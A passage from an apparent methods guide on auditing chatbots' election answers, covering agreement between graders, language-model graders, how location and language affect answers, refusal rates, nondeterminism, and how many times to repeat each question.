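An audit is much more accurate when several people grade each answer. Suppose three graders with the same accuracy as before work independently, and an answer counts as wrong only if at least two of them flag it. Together they catch 97% of the errors and wrongly flag 0.7% of the good answers. For the chatbot with a true error rate of 5%, they would report 5.5% instead of 9.25%. The majority rule in the 2024 election test reduces grading errors in this way. A majority rule works less well if the graders tend to make the same mistakes, for example because they all rely on an outdated state website or the grading guide is ambiguous.

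### Agreement between graders

Auditors rarely know the true grades, so they usually report how often two graders agree. The raw percentage can be misleading when errors are rare, because two graders who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they choose which answers to reject at random.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

κ = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*)

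where *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of answers on which the graders agree and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each flags an answer. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

Suppose that two graders each flag 10% of 200 answers and agree on 90% of them. By chance they would both flag 1% and both approve 81%, so the expected chance agreement, *p<sub>e</sub>*, is 0.82 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44. Each grader flagged 20 answers, but only 10 were the same, so each approved half of the answers that the other flagged. If each had flagged 50% of the answers, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

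Both graders in this example would report an error rate of 10%, so a low kappa doesn't prove that the overall rate is wrong. It does mean that the list of bad answers depends on who graded them, and that a different pair of graders might well have reached a different total.

Agreement tends to be lower when graders judge tone and emphasis instead of facts. Kirgis and colleagues had two research assistants grade ChatGPT's replies to a delusional user. Because the grades were scores of varying strength, the researchers measured agreement with Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relation. The correlation between the two graders was 0.41 for the eight separate behaviors, such as flattery or escalation, and 0.52 when the researchers combined the behaviors into one harmful and one helpful score.

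A correlation of 0.41 means one assistant's scores accounted for only about 17% of the variation in the other's (0.41²). The score for a single reply is therefore weak evidence in that study. The averages are more dependable because each covers 280 replies, so chance differences between the graders largely cancel out. Averaging would not remove a consistent misreading of the grading guide. But the main results stayed the same when the researchers used one assistant's grades alone, or a language model's, so both assistants and the model would have had to share the misreading.

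### Language models as graders

The model in that study, a version of GPT-5, agreed with each assistant more closely than the assistants agreed with each other. Greater consistency would explain this more simply than better judgment. If each assistant's scores combined sound judgment with random variation, a grader with the same judgment and no random variation would correlate with each of them at about 0.64, the square root of the assistants' 0.41 correlation with each other. But all three graders could also agree because they apply the guide too literally. GPT-5 was also grading replies from ChatGPT's version of GPT-5, and a model may score answers that resemble its own too highly.

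Forum AI relied on AI graders for all its published figures. It had former cabinet officials, economists, journalists and other experts define good answers, then adjusted the graders until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time. No group of experts could have read all 12,542 answers in the time available, so the study would have been much smaller without the AI graders.

Whether 86% agreement is good enough depends on how common errors are. The judges disagreed with the experts in 14% of cases but found errors in only 9% of ChatGPT's answers. If the 86% applied to those answers and the experts also flagged 9%, the experts would have flagged only 2 of every 9 answers that the judges flagged, and kappa would be about 0.15. For Grok, where the judges found errors in 43% of answers, the same assumptions would give a kappa of 0.71. Agreement on ChatGPT's errors is probably better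 than this, because the 86% appears to cover judgments of neutrality and source quality as well as accuracy, and facts are easier to agree on. Still, separate agreement rates for each product and type of judgment would be far more informative than one overall figure.

A larger sample does not correct for judges' mistakes. With 12,542 independent answers, chance in the selection of questions would shift a 30% error rate by less than one percentage point in either direction. If the judges wrongly flagged 5% of good answers, they would add 3.5 points to that rate, whatever the sample size.

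Comparisons between products are more likely to be misleading, because a model grader may wrongly flag one chatbot's style more often than another's. Suppose two chatbots are both wrong 10% of the time, and a model grader catches 90% of the errors in each. If it wrongly flags 3% of the first chatbot's good answers and 12% of the second's, it will report error rates of 11.7% and 19.8%. The second chatbot might only use more technical language or cite sources that the grader can't open. Human graders can have such biases too, but an auditor can hide the chatbot's name from them and divide the answers among several people, whereas a single model applies the same bias to every answer.

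An audit's result can depend on which model grades the answers. In the moderation study by Lipphardt and colleagues, Claude Haiku rarely agreed with the human graders about ChatGPT. An auditor who had used only Claude Haiku as a grader would have reported a large and consistent difference between the website and the API, and repeating the grading with the same model would probably have confirmed it.

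## How location and language change the answers

Many auditors ask all their questions from one place and in English, so that neither location nor language can explain a difference between two chatbots. Wang, Baumann and colleagues, for example, sent every request from one network. *Algorithmic Auditing of LLM-based search engines (AALLM)* (2024), a methods report by AI Forensics, a nonprofit that investigates online platforms, argues instead that auditors have to study the influence of both, because chatbots are centered on the United States and on English. On this view, even a careful test in English from one American city describes only one group of users.

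Using a single location and language makes sense for comparing two chatbots, but not for estimating an error rate for all voters. Auditors who do this may also assume that location no longer affects their results, when they have only tested one location.

### How a chatbot gets a user's location

The Arizona voter who asks "How do I vote by mail?" hasn't said where she lives. The provider may still infer it from several signals:

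- Her network address usually indicates her country and often her city.
- Her account may have a country attached, from when she signed up or paid.
- Her phone or browser can share its coordinates if she allows it.
- Her browser's language setting gives a weak hint, since people use English and Spanish in many countries.
- She may name a place in the question or have named one in an earlier conversation.

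Developers who use an API can sometimes declare the user's location in the request. Location signals can conflict. If an auditor in Toronto sets a VPN to Phoenix but uses a Canadian account, the result depends on which signal the product uses.

Researchers first met this problem with search engines. For *Location, Location, Location* (2015), Kliman-Silver, Hannak and colleagues gave Google's mobile search page false coordinates for 59 places: 22 states, 22 Ohio counties and 15 voting districts in and around Cleveland. They ran each of 240 searches on five days, sending it twice at the same moment to measure noise. After allowing for that noise, they found that 18% to 34% of the results for local terms such as "bank" and "polling place" depended on location. For politicians' names and controversial subjects such as abortion, the differences were barely larger than the noise.

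All the searches came from machines in a single block of network addresses, so the local differences must have come from the coordinates. Kliman-Silver and colleagues also concluded that the network address mattered little, because 50 machines across the country received 94% identical results when they supplied the same coordinates. That check is less convincing, as it used the controversial searches, which hardly varied by location.

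Chen and Koudas (2026), in *Location, Location, Generation*, ran a similar test on chatbot models with web search. They wrote 300 questions that named no place. Of these, 100 asked for something nearby ("best plumber near me"), 100 had answers that depend on the place ("how much is sales tax on a car"), and 100 had nothing to do with location ("best robot vacuum"). They sent the questions through the APIs to small versions of the ChatGPT and Gemini models and collected 31,200 answers. In one experiment, they declared the user's location to ChatGPT as each of 19 cities. In another, they declared no location and connected to both models from Canada and, through VPNs, from New York, Los Angeles, London and Sydney.

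To compare two answers, they used the Jaccard index of the websites cited, which is the number of sites in both answers divided by the number in either. They asked every question twice under each condition and calculated

localization = mean *J*(same place) − mean *J*(different places)

where *J* is the Jaccard index. Suppose two answers from the same city cite five sites each and share three, while two answers from different cities share only two. The indexes are 3/7 and 2/8, so the localization is 0.43 − 0.25, or 0.18. A value of zero means that location made no difference beyond chance.

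| Type of question | ChatGPT, two declared US cities | ChatGPT, declared cities in two countries | ChatGPT, networks in two countries | Gemini, networks in two countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something nearby | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Answer depends on the place | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Unrelated to location | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

The two models responded to different location signals. ChatGPT's sources changed with the declared city, while the network address had no measurable effect. Gemini's sources changed with the country of the network, even for questions about robot vacuums, and declared coordinates made no difference in a pilot test. Using a VPN would therefore not have simulated an Arizona user for ChatGPT, nor would declaring Phoenix in the request have done so for Gemini.

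A test that sets no location isn't neutral either, because the chatbot may assume one. When Chen and Koudas left the location out, ChatGPT mostly treated the user as a generic American, while Gemini used the country of the network connection. An auditor in Canada who asked both models the same English questions would therefore be comparing answers for a generic American with answers for a Canadian, and could mistake the differences for ones in quality.

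An audit also can't safely use one city to represent its neighbors. In the 2015 search study, results differed more as distance grew, but ChatGPT's answers to "near me" questions differed about as much between cities less than 1,000 km apart as between those more than 3,000 km apart. Among questions whose answers depend on the place, those about public services, the topic closest to voting, showed the strongest effect, with a localization of 0.57 between US cities. ChatGPT was citing each state's own government sites, as it should. That figure comes from only ten questions, and a change in sources doesn't by itself make an answer better or worse.

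These results come from two APIs in October 2026. The consumer apps may also use the account's country, the phone's coordinates or the browser's language, none of which the experiment varied. In the study by Hannák and colleagues, Google Search evidently had some signal about real users besides their network address.

### Naming the state in the question

Many election auditors avoid the problem by naming the state in the question, as States United did when it asked "where is my closest polling location in [state]?" This lets auditors work from anywhere and grade each answer against one state's rules. But the question is then more specific than the one many residents ask.

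In a test by Chen and Koudas, ChatGPT asked for a ZIP code or city in response to 63% of "near me" questions when no location was declared, and 4% when one was. An Arizona resident who leaves out the state may likewise get a follow-up question or a general answer from national sources. An audit that always includes "in Arizona" in its questions would never record these responses. A resident whose phone shares its coordinates might get a more specific answer that names the right county office.

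Naming the state also doesn't remove the other location signals. ChatGPT's sources still differed between places when the model's search queries named no location (localization 0.17), which Chen and Koudas attribute to the search service behind the model. If an auditor in Toronto asks about Arizona, the model may search for Arizona's rules while the search service favors Canadian pages. The experiment doesn't show how a named state and a conflicting network address combine, because none of its questions named a place.

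Where a voter lives also changes how hard the question is. In an audit by de la Fuente and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, 28% of answers about Ohio were outdated or inaccurate, compared with 7% for Georgia. For Arizona, five of the six models gave an old deadline of five business days for fixing a mismatched signature on a mail ballot. The law allows five calendar days for 2026. Auditors can find these errors from anywhere by asking about enough states, but changing their network address would not have revealed them. The ISD researchers chose their ten states partly for recent rule changes and past controversies, so their results probably overstate the national error rate.

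### Why a borrowed address may not pass for a home

A VPN or proxy sends an auditor's traffic through another machine, so the chatbot provider sees that machine's address instead of the auditor's. Commercial VPNs usually run on servers in data centers, whose addresses belong to hosting companies rather than household internet providers. Anyone can look up who owns an address, so the chatbot provider can block this traffic, demand a CAPTCHA or treat it as automated.

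*Digital Gatekeeping* (2025), an audit of search results about the Israel-Palestine conflict, acknowledges that its findings could be affected if search engines detected its bots. The bots met few CAPTCHAs, but a search engine that detected them might still have handled their searches differently. An auditor can see when a site blocks a VPN, but not when it gives the VPN a different answer than a household would get.

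In Chen and Koudas's chatbot test, Gemini's sources did not differ between New York and Los Angeles, which suggests that it used only the user's country. But the test used VPNs for both cities, which could affect this main result. Chen and Koudas acknowledge that Gemini may localize more finely for home connections.

AI Forensics uses residential IP addresses, which internet providers assign to homes. Its software fills in question templates, translates them, and sends each one to Microsoft's Copilot chatbot through a proxy server in the chosen country. In its first full use, 119 templates produced 11,164 prompts covering five countries and five languages. A residential address removes one sign of an audit but leaves others, such as a new account, an English-language browser, and a thousand questions about elections. To check whether the proxy gets the same answers as residents, the auditors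 could have a few residents ask some of the same questions at the same time.

Some auditors use language as a substitute for location. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, sent searches from five European countries before the 2024 European Parliament elections. For ChatGPT and Copilot, they simulated each country by writing the prompt in its main language. This is easy to do, but a prompt in German could come from Austria or Germany, and a prompt in English is weak evidence that the user is a voter in Ireland. A difference between the German and Polish answers could also come from the language itself rather than the country.

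When a multilingual user asks about a law or a deadline without naming a country, the chatbot has to assume one. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) audits this assumption in seven American and Chinese models. An answer can be correct for Mexico and useless to a Spanish speaker in Texas, so a grader has to know which country the user was in.

### Four ways that language affects an answer

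Language can affect answers through the model's training. Models learn from much more English text than Spanish, and detailed accounts of topics such as Ohio's rules on provisional ballots are probably rare in Spanish. Outsiders can't inspect the training data, but answers given without a web search give some indication of its effect because the model has to rely on what it learned. In the ISD audit, only about a third of the answers that cited no sources were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were. These answers may also have involved harder questions or weaker models more often, so training is only one possible cause.

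When a model does search, language can change what it finds. According to ISD, de la Fuente told the Spanish-language fact-checking outlet Factchequeado that the models' imprecision in Spanish may be due to fewer available sources. Gardner reports that only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers led to a Spanish-language page. For the rest, the model had to translate the rules from English into Spanish. De la Fuente and colleagues found that literal translation sometimes merged distinct terms, such as those for voting locations and county election offices.

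Chatbots sometimes perform better in other languages than in English, so auditors can't assume that English results are the best case. The Social Science Research Council describes a NewsGuard audit of news questions in seven languages. Chatbots failed 55% of the time in Russian, 48% in Spanish, 43% in English and 34% in French. NewsGuard blamed the high rates in Russian and Chinese on low-quality sources and state-controlled narratives in those languages.

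Safety filters can also differ by language, since a filter may not recognize the same question equally well in English and Greek. In 2024, AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* reported that the group's research had led to substantially better election safeguards for Copilot in German. The need for repairs in one language suggests that auditors have to test each language separately.

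The auditor's translation can change the question. For example, ISD asked in English why Colorado is "against cleaning" voter rolls, but in Spanish why it refuses to purge them, which is more hostile. Auditors who try to avoid this by translating word for word may produce a question that no Spanish speaker would ask.

Even a good translation represents only one way of writing the language. Amazon's shopping chatbot, Rufus, gave lower-quality answers to prompts in minoritized dialects of English, and typos made the problem worse. A fixed list of prompts in standard English or Spanish would miss such a gap. To find it, auditors have to write questions as speakers of the dialect would, ask about things the product's users want, and continue the conversation in that dialect.

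### English and Spanish answers about voting

The ISD audit, which de la Fuente and colleagues carried out in June 2026, is among the more detailed comparisons of two languages. They wrote 15 ordinary voting questions and five misleading ones for each of ten states, and put them to six models in English and Spanish. The researchers confirm that they collected one answer for each combination, or 2,400 in total. They questioned Meta's chatbot by hand through a VPN and the other five models through an API. They "geolocated" the API requests in each state but don't explain which signal they used. This omission matters less for the language comparison, because they treated both languages the same way.

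Answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete 71% of the time in English and 55% of the time in Spanish. About ten points of this 16-point gap came from answers that were correct but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline or the option of a provisional ballot. The rest came from outdated or inaccurate answers, which made up 12% of answers in English and 18% in Spanish. The Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones or longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

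With 900 answers in each language, the overall gap is too large to be chance. If the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 12 to 20 points. Results for individual models are less certain because they rest on only 150 answers per language. Meta's Muse Spark fell from 61% to 38%, a drop of 23 points, with an interval of 12 to 34 points by the same calculation. GPT-5.5 fell from 89% to 82%, which could be chance.

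An audit that asks each question once in each language can't show whether language changed the answer to any single question. Suppose a model answers a question fully 70% of the time in both English and Spanish. It would give a full answer in English but not in Spanish 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3), and do the opposite just as often. A journalist looking for striking examples would find many such pairs even if language had no effect.

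All six models did worse in Spanish, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they all received the same translated prompts. In the published lists, the Spanish versions of seven of the 150 ordinary questions omit a follow-up question, and two omit the name of the state. For example, the English prompt for Pennsylvania asks "Can I vote by mail in Pennsylvania?" and then whether voters need to request a ballot every year, but the Spanish prompt asks only the first question. An answer that doesn't mention requesting a ballot may therefore be a reasonable response to the Spanish prompt.

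The question about voting by mail also had one of the largest gaps between languages. Only 42% of the Spanish answers were complete, 35 points below the English figure. With 60 answers per language, that is about 25 complete answers in Spanish and 46 in English, a difference of 21. The Spanish prompts for Michigan and Pennsylvania lacked the follow-up, and those two states supplied 12 answers in each language. At least one of their Spanish answers was complete, so they can account for at most 11 of the 21. The other eight states, where the wording matched, must therefore have had a gap of at least 10 answers out of 48, or about 21 points. The translations may have widened the overall gap on this question, but they can't explain all of it.

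The gap nearly disappeared for the misleading questions. The models rejected the false claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. Rejecting a well-known claim about voting machines takes less local detail than explaining how to vote in Minnesota. An auditor who had tested only false claims would have found almost no difference in accuracy between the languages. The Spanish answers were still harder to check, since one in six had no linked sources, compared with about 3% in English.

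Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* reported an earlier test, in 2024, that put the same 25 questions to five models in both languages. Inaccurate information appeared in 52% of the Spanish answers and 43% of the English ones. With 125 answers in each language, chance alone could explain that gap. The larger ISD study pointed the same way, which makes a real difference more believable, though every model had been replaced by the time it was done.

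### Copilot's election filter in ten languages

Gaps can be far larger when a filter decides whether the user gets an answer. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, tested how often Copilot blocked questions about the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. They wrote 50 questions on each election, translated them into nine other languages with Google Translate, and had native speakers check the translations. They sent each version twice, for 2,000 queries in all.

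Copilot blocked 93% of the English questions about the European elections but only 23% of the Greek ones. For the US election, the rates ranged from 96% in English to 20% in German. The number of speakers doesn't explain the pattern, since Copilot blocked German questions less often than Polish ones. Each rate is based on about 100 queries, so differences of 70 points are far too large to be chance.

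The study's smaller differences are less certain. For 20 questions that had close equivalents for both elections, Copilot blocked 45% of the Dutch versions about the US election (18 of 40 queries) and 25% of those about the European election (10 of 40). Each set of 40 was 20 questions asked twice, so chance in the choice of questions could produce such a gap.

The researchers used a Dutch network address wherever they could, which let them attribute the differences to language. The Greek result therefore applies to someone writing in Greek from the Netherlands. A voter in Athens might have had a different result if Copilot's filtering also depended on the user's country. To separate the effects of language and country, an auditor would need to send questions in both Greek and English from both countries. When Stanusch and colleagues repeated part of the test three months later, the rate had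 dropped to roughly 30% in all four languages they checked, including English.

A high blocking rate protects voters when the requests are for campaign disinformation, but leaves them without help when the questions are about registration. Blocking also affects how many errors users see. If 10% of the answers that got through were wrong in both languages, 100 English questions about the European elections would have produced 7 answers and 0.7 errors, while 100 Greek questions would have produced 77 answers and 7.7 errors.

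### Refusals and the denominator

Auditors who compare languages must decide how to treat questions that get no answer. Gardner reports that in the IFPG study of the 2026 midterms, 32% of the Spanish results for voting questions were "a refusal, an error or no answer", compared with 14% of the English results. The comparison covered four questions in Arizona, Nevada and Texas from September onward.

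Suppose that in each language 10 of every 100 questions receive a wrong answer. In Spanish, 68 questions got an answer, so 10/68, or 14.7%, of the answers are wrong. In English, 86 questions got an answer, so 10/86, or 11.6%, are wrong. From the same data, one auditor could report that Spanish speakers are no more likely to be misinformed than English speakers, and another that Spanish answers are about a quarter more likely to be wrong than English ones.

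If instead 12% of answers were wrong in both languages, the comparison would reverse, with Spanish speakers receiving about 8 wrong answers per 100 questions and English speakers about 10. A per-question count would make the chatbot look safer in Spanish only because it answered fewer questions in that language.

The rate per question measures how often people who ask are misinformed, while the rate per answer measures how far they can trust a reply. Neither reflects the harm of getting no reply, so auditors need to publish the share of unanswered questions next to either rate. The unanswered questions may also have been the hardest ones. If a chatbot that gave 10 wrong answers per 100 questions in each language had answered every question, it could have been wrong on 10 to 42 of the Spanish questions and 10 to 24 of the English ones. Those ranges overlap so much that auditors can't tell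 from the errors in the remaining answers which language the model is more accurate in when asked about the rules.

The reason an answer is missing also matters. IFPG's category for missing answers combines deliberate refusals with technical errors and blank results, but a crash in the auditor's software isn't evidence of the chatbot's policy. One of the seven products, Google's AI Overviews, shows summaries above search results for only some searches. Unlike a blank page, a refusal that links to the state's election office may serve a voter better than a confident answer with last year's deadline.

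With only four questions, a single one could account for the whole 18-point gap. If each made up a quarter of the sample, a question that the products nearly always answered in English and nearly always blocked in Spanish could raise the Spanish rate by as much as 25 points. Results for each question and product would show whether Spanish speakers face a general barrier or one badly tuned filter.

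## How many times each question must be asked

A voter who gets the wrong deadline for returning a mail ballot might get the right one by asking again. An auditor who asks each question once records only one of the chatbot's possible answers, so the published error rate depends partly on chance. Repeating questions reduces this effect, but each repeat takes money and grading time that the auditor could spend on a new question.

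### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

Developers can often turn off the random choice of words by setting the temperature to zero in the API, so that the software always picks the word with the highest score. Even then, the same prompt often produces different answers.

Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), traced this variation mainly to the way servers process requests in batches. Computers round numbers, so the order of the steps in a calculation can change the result. If a computer keeps only three digits, adding 4 to 1,000 and then adding 4 again gives 1,000, because it rounds away each 4. Adding the two 4s first, then adding their sum to 1,000, gives 1,010. A server may order its sums differently for a small batch than for a large one, and the size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service. Their traffic can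 therefore slightly change the scores of the words in a voter's answer. When two words are nearly tied, this can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". An auditor grading accuracy would have accepted both answers.

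When the company rewrote the calculations so that the order of the sums no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, the best version of the fix took 42 seconds to do what the standard software did in 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option for SGLang, a program for running language models. These fixes help researchers who run a model themselves, but someone auditing ChatGPT has no control over OpenAI's servers. The product also adds other sources of variation, such as web searches that return different pages.

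Setting the temperature to zero can also hide errors. Suppose a chatbot answers every yes-or-no question in an audit wrongly 30% of the time. At temperature zero it would always give the more likely answer, which is the right one, so the audit would find none of the errors that users see. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise, unless the aim is to study the model at the new setting. Running each question several times and grading only the most common answer can hide errors in the same way.

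### How much repeated answers differ

In October 2023, four people typed the same 28 questions about Russia's war in Ukraine into Perplexity, Google Bard and Bing Chat, starting a new chat for each question. *Stochastic lies* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024) compared the 336 answers with a baseline written by experts on Russian disinformation. The share of answers that fully agreed with the baseline was 73% for Bard, 64% for Perplexity and 56% for Bing Chat.

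The researchers also compared the four runs of each chatbot in pairs. Two runs of Perplexity received different accuracy grades on 3% of the questions, while two runs of Bing Chat differed on 53%. When asked whether Ukraine had committed genocide in the Donbas region, Bard said no in one run and treated it as a realistic possibility in another. Two runs of Bard also differed by as much as 50% in whether they rebutted the Russian claim.

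Those accuracy figures correspond to one and 15 of the 28 questions. The grades included "partially true" and "no response", so a difference between two runs was not always a reversal. A different person entered the questions for each run, and although everyone used the same university network, the researchers could not rule out some personalization. Some differences may also be grading errors. Even so, an auditor who asked Bing Chat each question only once would have had little basis for calling any answer typical.

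Newer products' answers still vary a great deal when users ask for a list of recommendations or examples. For *Ask Again* (2026), Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer sent 200 prompts to the ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity websites in July 2026, from Germany and the United States, 50 times each. Two answers to the same prompt, from the same product and country, named different first items 32% of the time. On average, 60% of the items that appeared in either answer appeared in both. Answers collected close together in time were no more alike than those collected further apart, so updates during the four days of testing don't explain the variation.

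Explanatory answers tend to be more consistent, at least in their general meaning. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports highly consistent answers to 15 questions about bird flu, each asked 30 times in its original form and in five rephrased forms. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) ran 270 computer security prompts ten times each. Depending on the model, the answers mostly supported one another on 90% to 97% of the prompts. But such an average can miss a contradiction on a single fact. When the researchers asked Claude 4.7 whether HTTPS makes a website safe, one answer said it guarantees both encryption and domain validation, and another said it guarantees only encryption. Both answers had scored at least 9 for quality.

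Total scores are even steadier than individual answers, because an answer that changes from right to wrong often cancels one that changes the other way. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), total scores varied by only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points over five runs. The researchers warn that a stable answer can still be wrong. When five of six models gave an outdated Arizona deadline for fixing a mismatched signature, for example, asking them again might well have produced the same mistake.

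Auditors can't safely reuse the number of runs from another study, because consistency depends on both the model and the question. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), models answered survey questions as invented respondents, ten times each. On one question, agreement between runs (where 1 is perfect) was 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, but 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that differences between individual prompts accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in stability, while topic, product and country together accounted for less than 5%. Prompts the researchers wrote themselves were more stable than prompts from existing collections, so auditors who write their own questions may underestimate how much answers vary for the public.

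### The margin of error for repeated questions

Suppose an auditor draws *n* questions at random from those that voters ask, and puts each one to a chatbot *k* times. Question *i* has its own probability *p<sub>i</sub>* of getting a wrong answer. The variation in the results then has two parts. Let *B* be the variance of *p<sub>i</sub>* between questions, which is large if some questions are much harder than others. Let *W* be the average of *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*), the variance between runs of the same question. The variance of the estimated error rate is

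Var = *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*)

Running each question more times shrinks only the second term. Even with a million runs of each question, *B*/*n* would remain, because the auditor might have drawn an unusually hard or easy set of questions.

If *E* is the overall error rate, *B* and *W* add up to *E*(1 − *E*). Let *r* be the share of this total that lies between questions, *B*/(*B* + *W*). The formula then becomes

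Var = [*E*(1 − *E*) / (*nk*)] · [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

The first bracket is the variance that *nk* independent answers would have. The second is the design effect, the factor by which repeating questions increases that variance. If the chatbot always gets some questions right and always gets the others wrong, *r* is 1 and the extra runs add no information. If every question has the same chance of an error, *r* is 0 and a repeat is as useful as a new question.

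Suppose an audit asks 50 questions eight times each and finds errors in 14% of the 400 answers. An auditor who treated the answers as independent would report a 95% margin of error of 3.4 points. If *r*, the correlation between answers to the same question, is 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.6, or 5.2, and the margin is 3.4 × √5.2, or about 7.8 points. The error rate could then plausibly be from 6% to 22%, instead of 11% to 17%. The 400 answers contain about as much information as 77 independent ones.

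With the same error rate and the same *r*, other ways of dividing up 400 answers would give these margins:

| Questions | Runs of each question | Design effect | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.4 points |
| 200 | 2 | 1.6 | 4.3 points |
| 100 | 4 | 2.8 | 5.7 points |
| 50 | 8 | 5.2 | 7.8 points |
| 25 | 16 | 10.0 | 10.8 points |

An auditor with only 50 questions would have a margin of 9.6 points after asking each one once. Asking each one eight times would reduce it to 7.8, and no number of repeats could bring it below about 7.5.

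Auditors can calculate the right margin of error without knowing *r*. As Miller recommends, they can average each question's runs into one score and compute the standard error from those *n* scores. The differences between the scores already reflect both kinds of variation.

All of this assumes that the 50 questions represent a larger set. If the auditor only wants to know how the chatbot handles those 50, for example because they are the complete list on a state's help page, the differences between questions no longer add uncertainty. The variance is then *W*/(*nk*) and the margin is about 2.2 points. The margin of 3.4 points is therefore too large for a claim about the list, though it is too small for a claim about voters' questions in general.

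Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found errors of this kind in both directions. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, running each problem five times with each of two prompts. Treating all the runs as independent produced intervals about half as wide as they should be for claims about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for claims about those 99. With the correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighboring models in the ranking were too close to separate.

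In their data, *r* ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. About 80% of the time, a model either solved a problem in all five runs or failed in all five. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the interval by 14% for the median model and 23% at most. These figures come from programming problems at a temperature of 0.3, so *r* could be lower for a chatbot that answers voting questions at a higher temperature.

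For a fixed list of questions, an auditor can also calculate the uncertainty interval from the disagreements between runs, using a method proposed in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026). In a replay of a coding test with 1,100 answers per model, the method gave narrower intervals than a simpler baseline for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%.

### Using a pilot to set the number of runs

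A small pilot with two runs of each question is enough to estimate *r*. Two runs of question *i* get different grades if the first is wrong and the second right, or the reverse, which happens with probability 2*p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*). Averaged over all the questions, this is twice *W*. If *d* is the share of questions on which two runs disagree, then

*W* = *d*/2 and *r* = 1 − *d* / [2*E*(1 − *E*)]

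Suppose the pilot finds errors in 14% of answers and disagreement on 9.6% of questions. *W* is then 0.048, the total variance is 0.14 × 0.86, or 0.12, and *r* is 0.6, as in the example above. If test-retest agreement were instead 95%, the same error rate would give an *r* of 0.79.

A pilot gives only a rough estimate of *r*. If two runs disagree on 10 of 100 questions, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5.5% to 17%, and *r* from about 0.3 to 0.8. Larger pilots give more accurate estimates. Zhou and colleagues simulated pilots with two or three runs on half of their problems, and the estimate of *r* was off by about 0.1 on average.

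The best number of runs also depends on costs. If writing a new question and establishing its correct answer costs *c<sub>q</sub>*, and collecting and grading one answer costs *c<sub>a</sub>*, the number of runs that gives the smallest margin for a given budget is

*k* = √[(*W*/*B*) · (*c<sub>q</sub>*/*c<sub>a</sub>*)]

Suppose *r* is 0.6 and each new question costs $20 because someone has to look up the election rules. If an expert grades each answer for $5, the formula gives 1.6, or about two runs per question. If a script collects the answers and a model grades them for five cents each, the formula gives 16 runs. Missing the exact optimum usually widens the margin of error only slightly. In the five-cent case, with the same budget, the margin would be about 3% wider with five runs per question than with 16, and about 24% wider with a single run.

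### New questions or more repeats

Advice about repeats can seem contradictory. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimated scores on MMLU, a knowledge test, with a fixed number of requests. Asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the requests for new questions first and then for new wordings. But Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that even 25 runs of a prompt were sometimes too few.

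The two studies estimated different things. For an average over many questions, a new question nearly always helps more than a repeat, because it reduces both parts of the variance. When auditors run out of questions, rewording the ones they have can be more informative than repeating them exactly, because it also shows whether the wording matters. But for a claim about one question, such as which product a chatbot recommends first, answers to other questions don't help.

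The number of runs needed to identify the item that most often comes first depends on how far it leads the next. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues tested how often a small sample of runs would identify the leading item from a full set of 50. Eight runs almost always did so when the lead was at least 40 percentage points, as it was for seven in ten combinations of prompt, product and country. When the lead was 10 points or less, eight runs identified the leading item only about half the time, and 25 runs about three times in five. In close cases, the researchers recommend publishing how often each item came first instead of naming a winner.

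Repeats also help auditors find occasional errors. If a chatbot answers a question wrongly with probability *q*, the chance that *k* independent runs all miss the error is (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>. For an error that occurs 20% of the time, this chance is 0.8 with one run and 0.11 with ten.

| How often the answer is wrong | Chance that one run misses the error | Chance that ten runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
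|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.11 | 14 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.60 | 59 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 299 |

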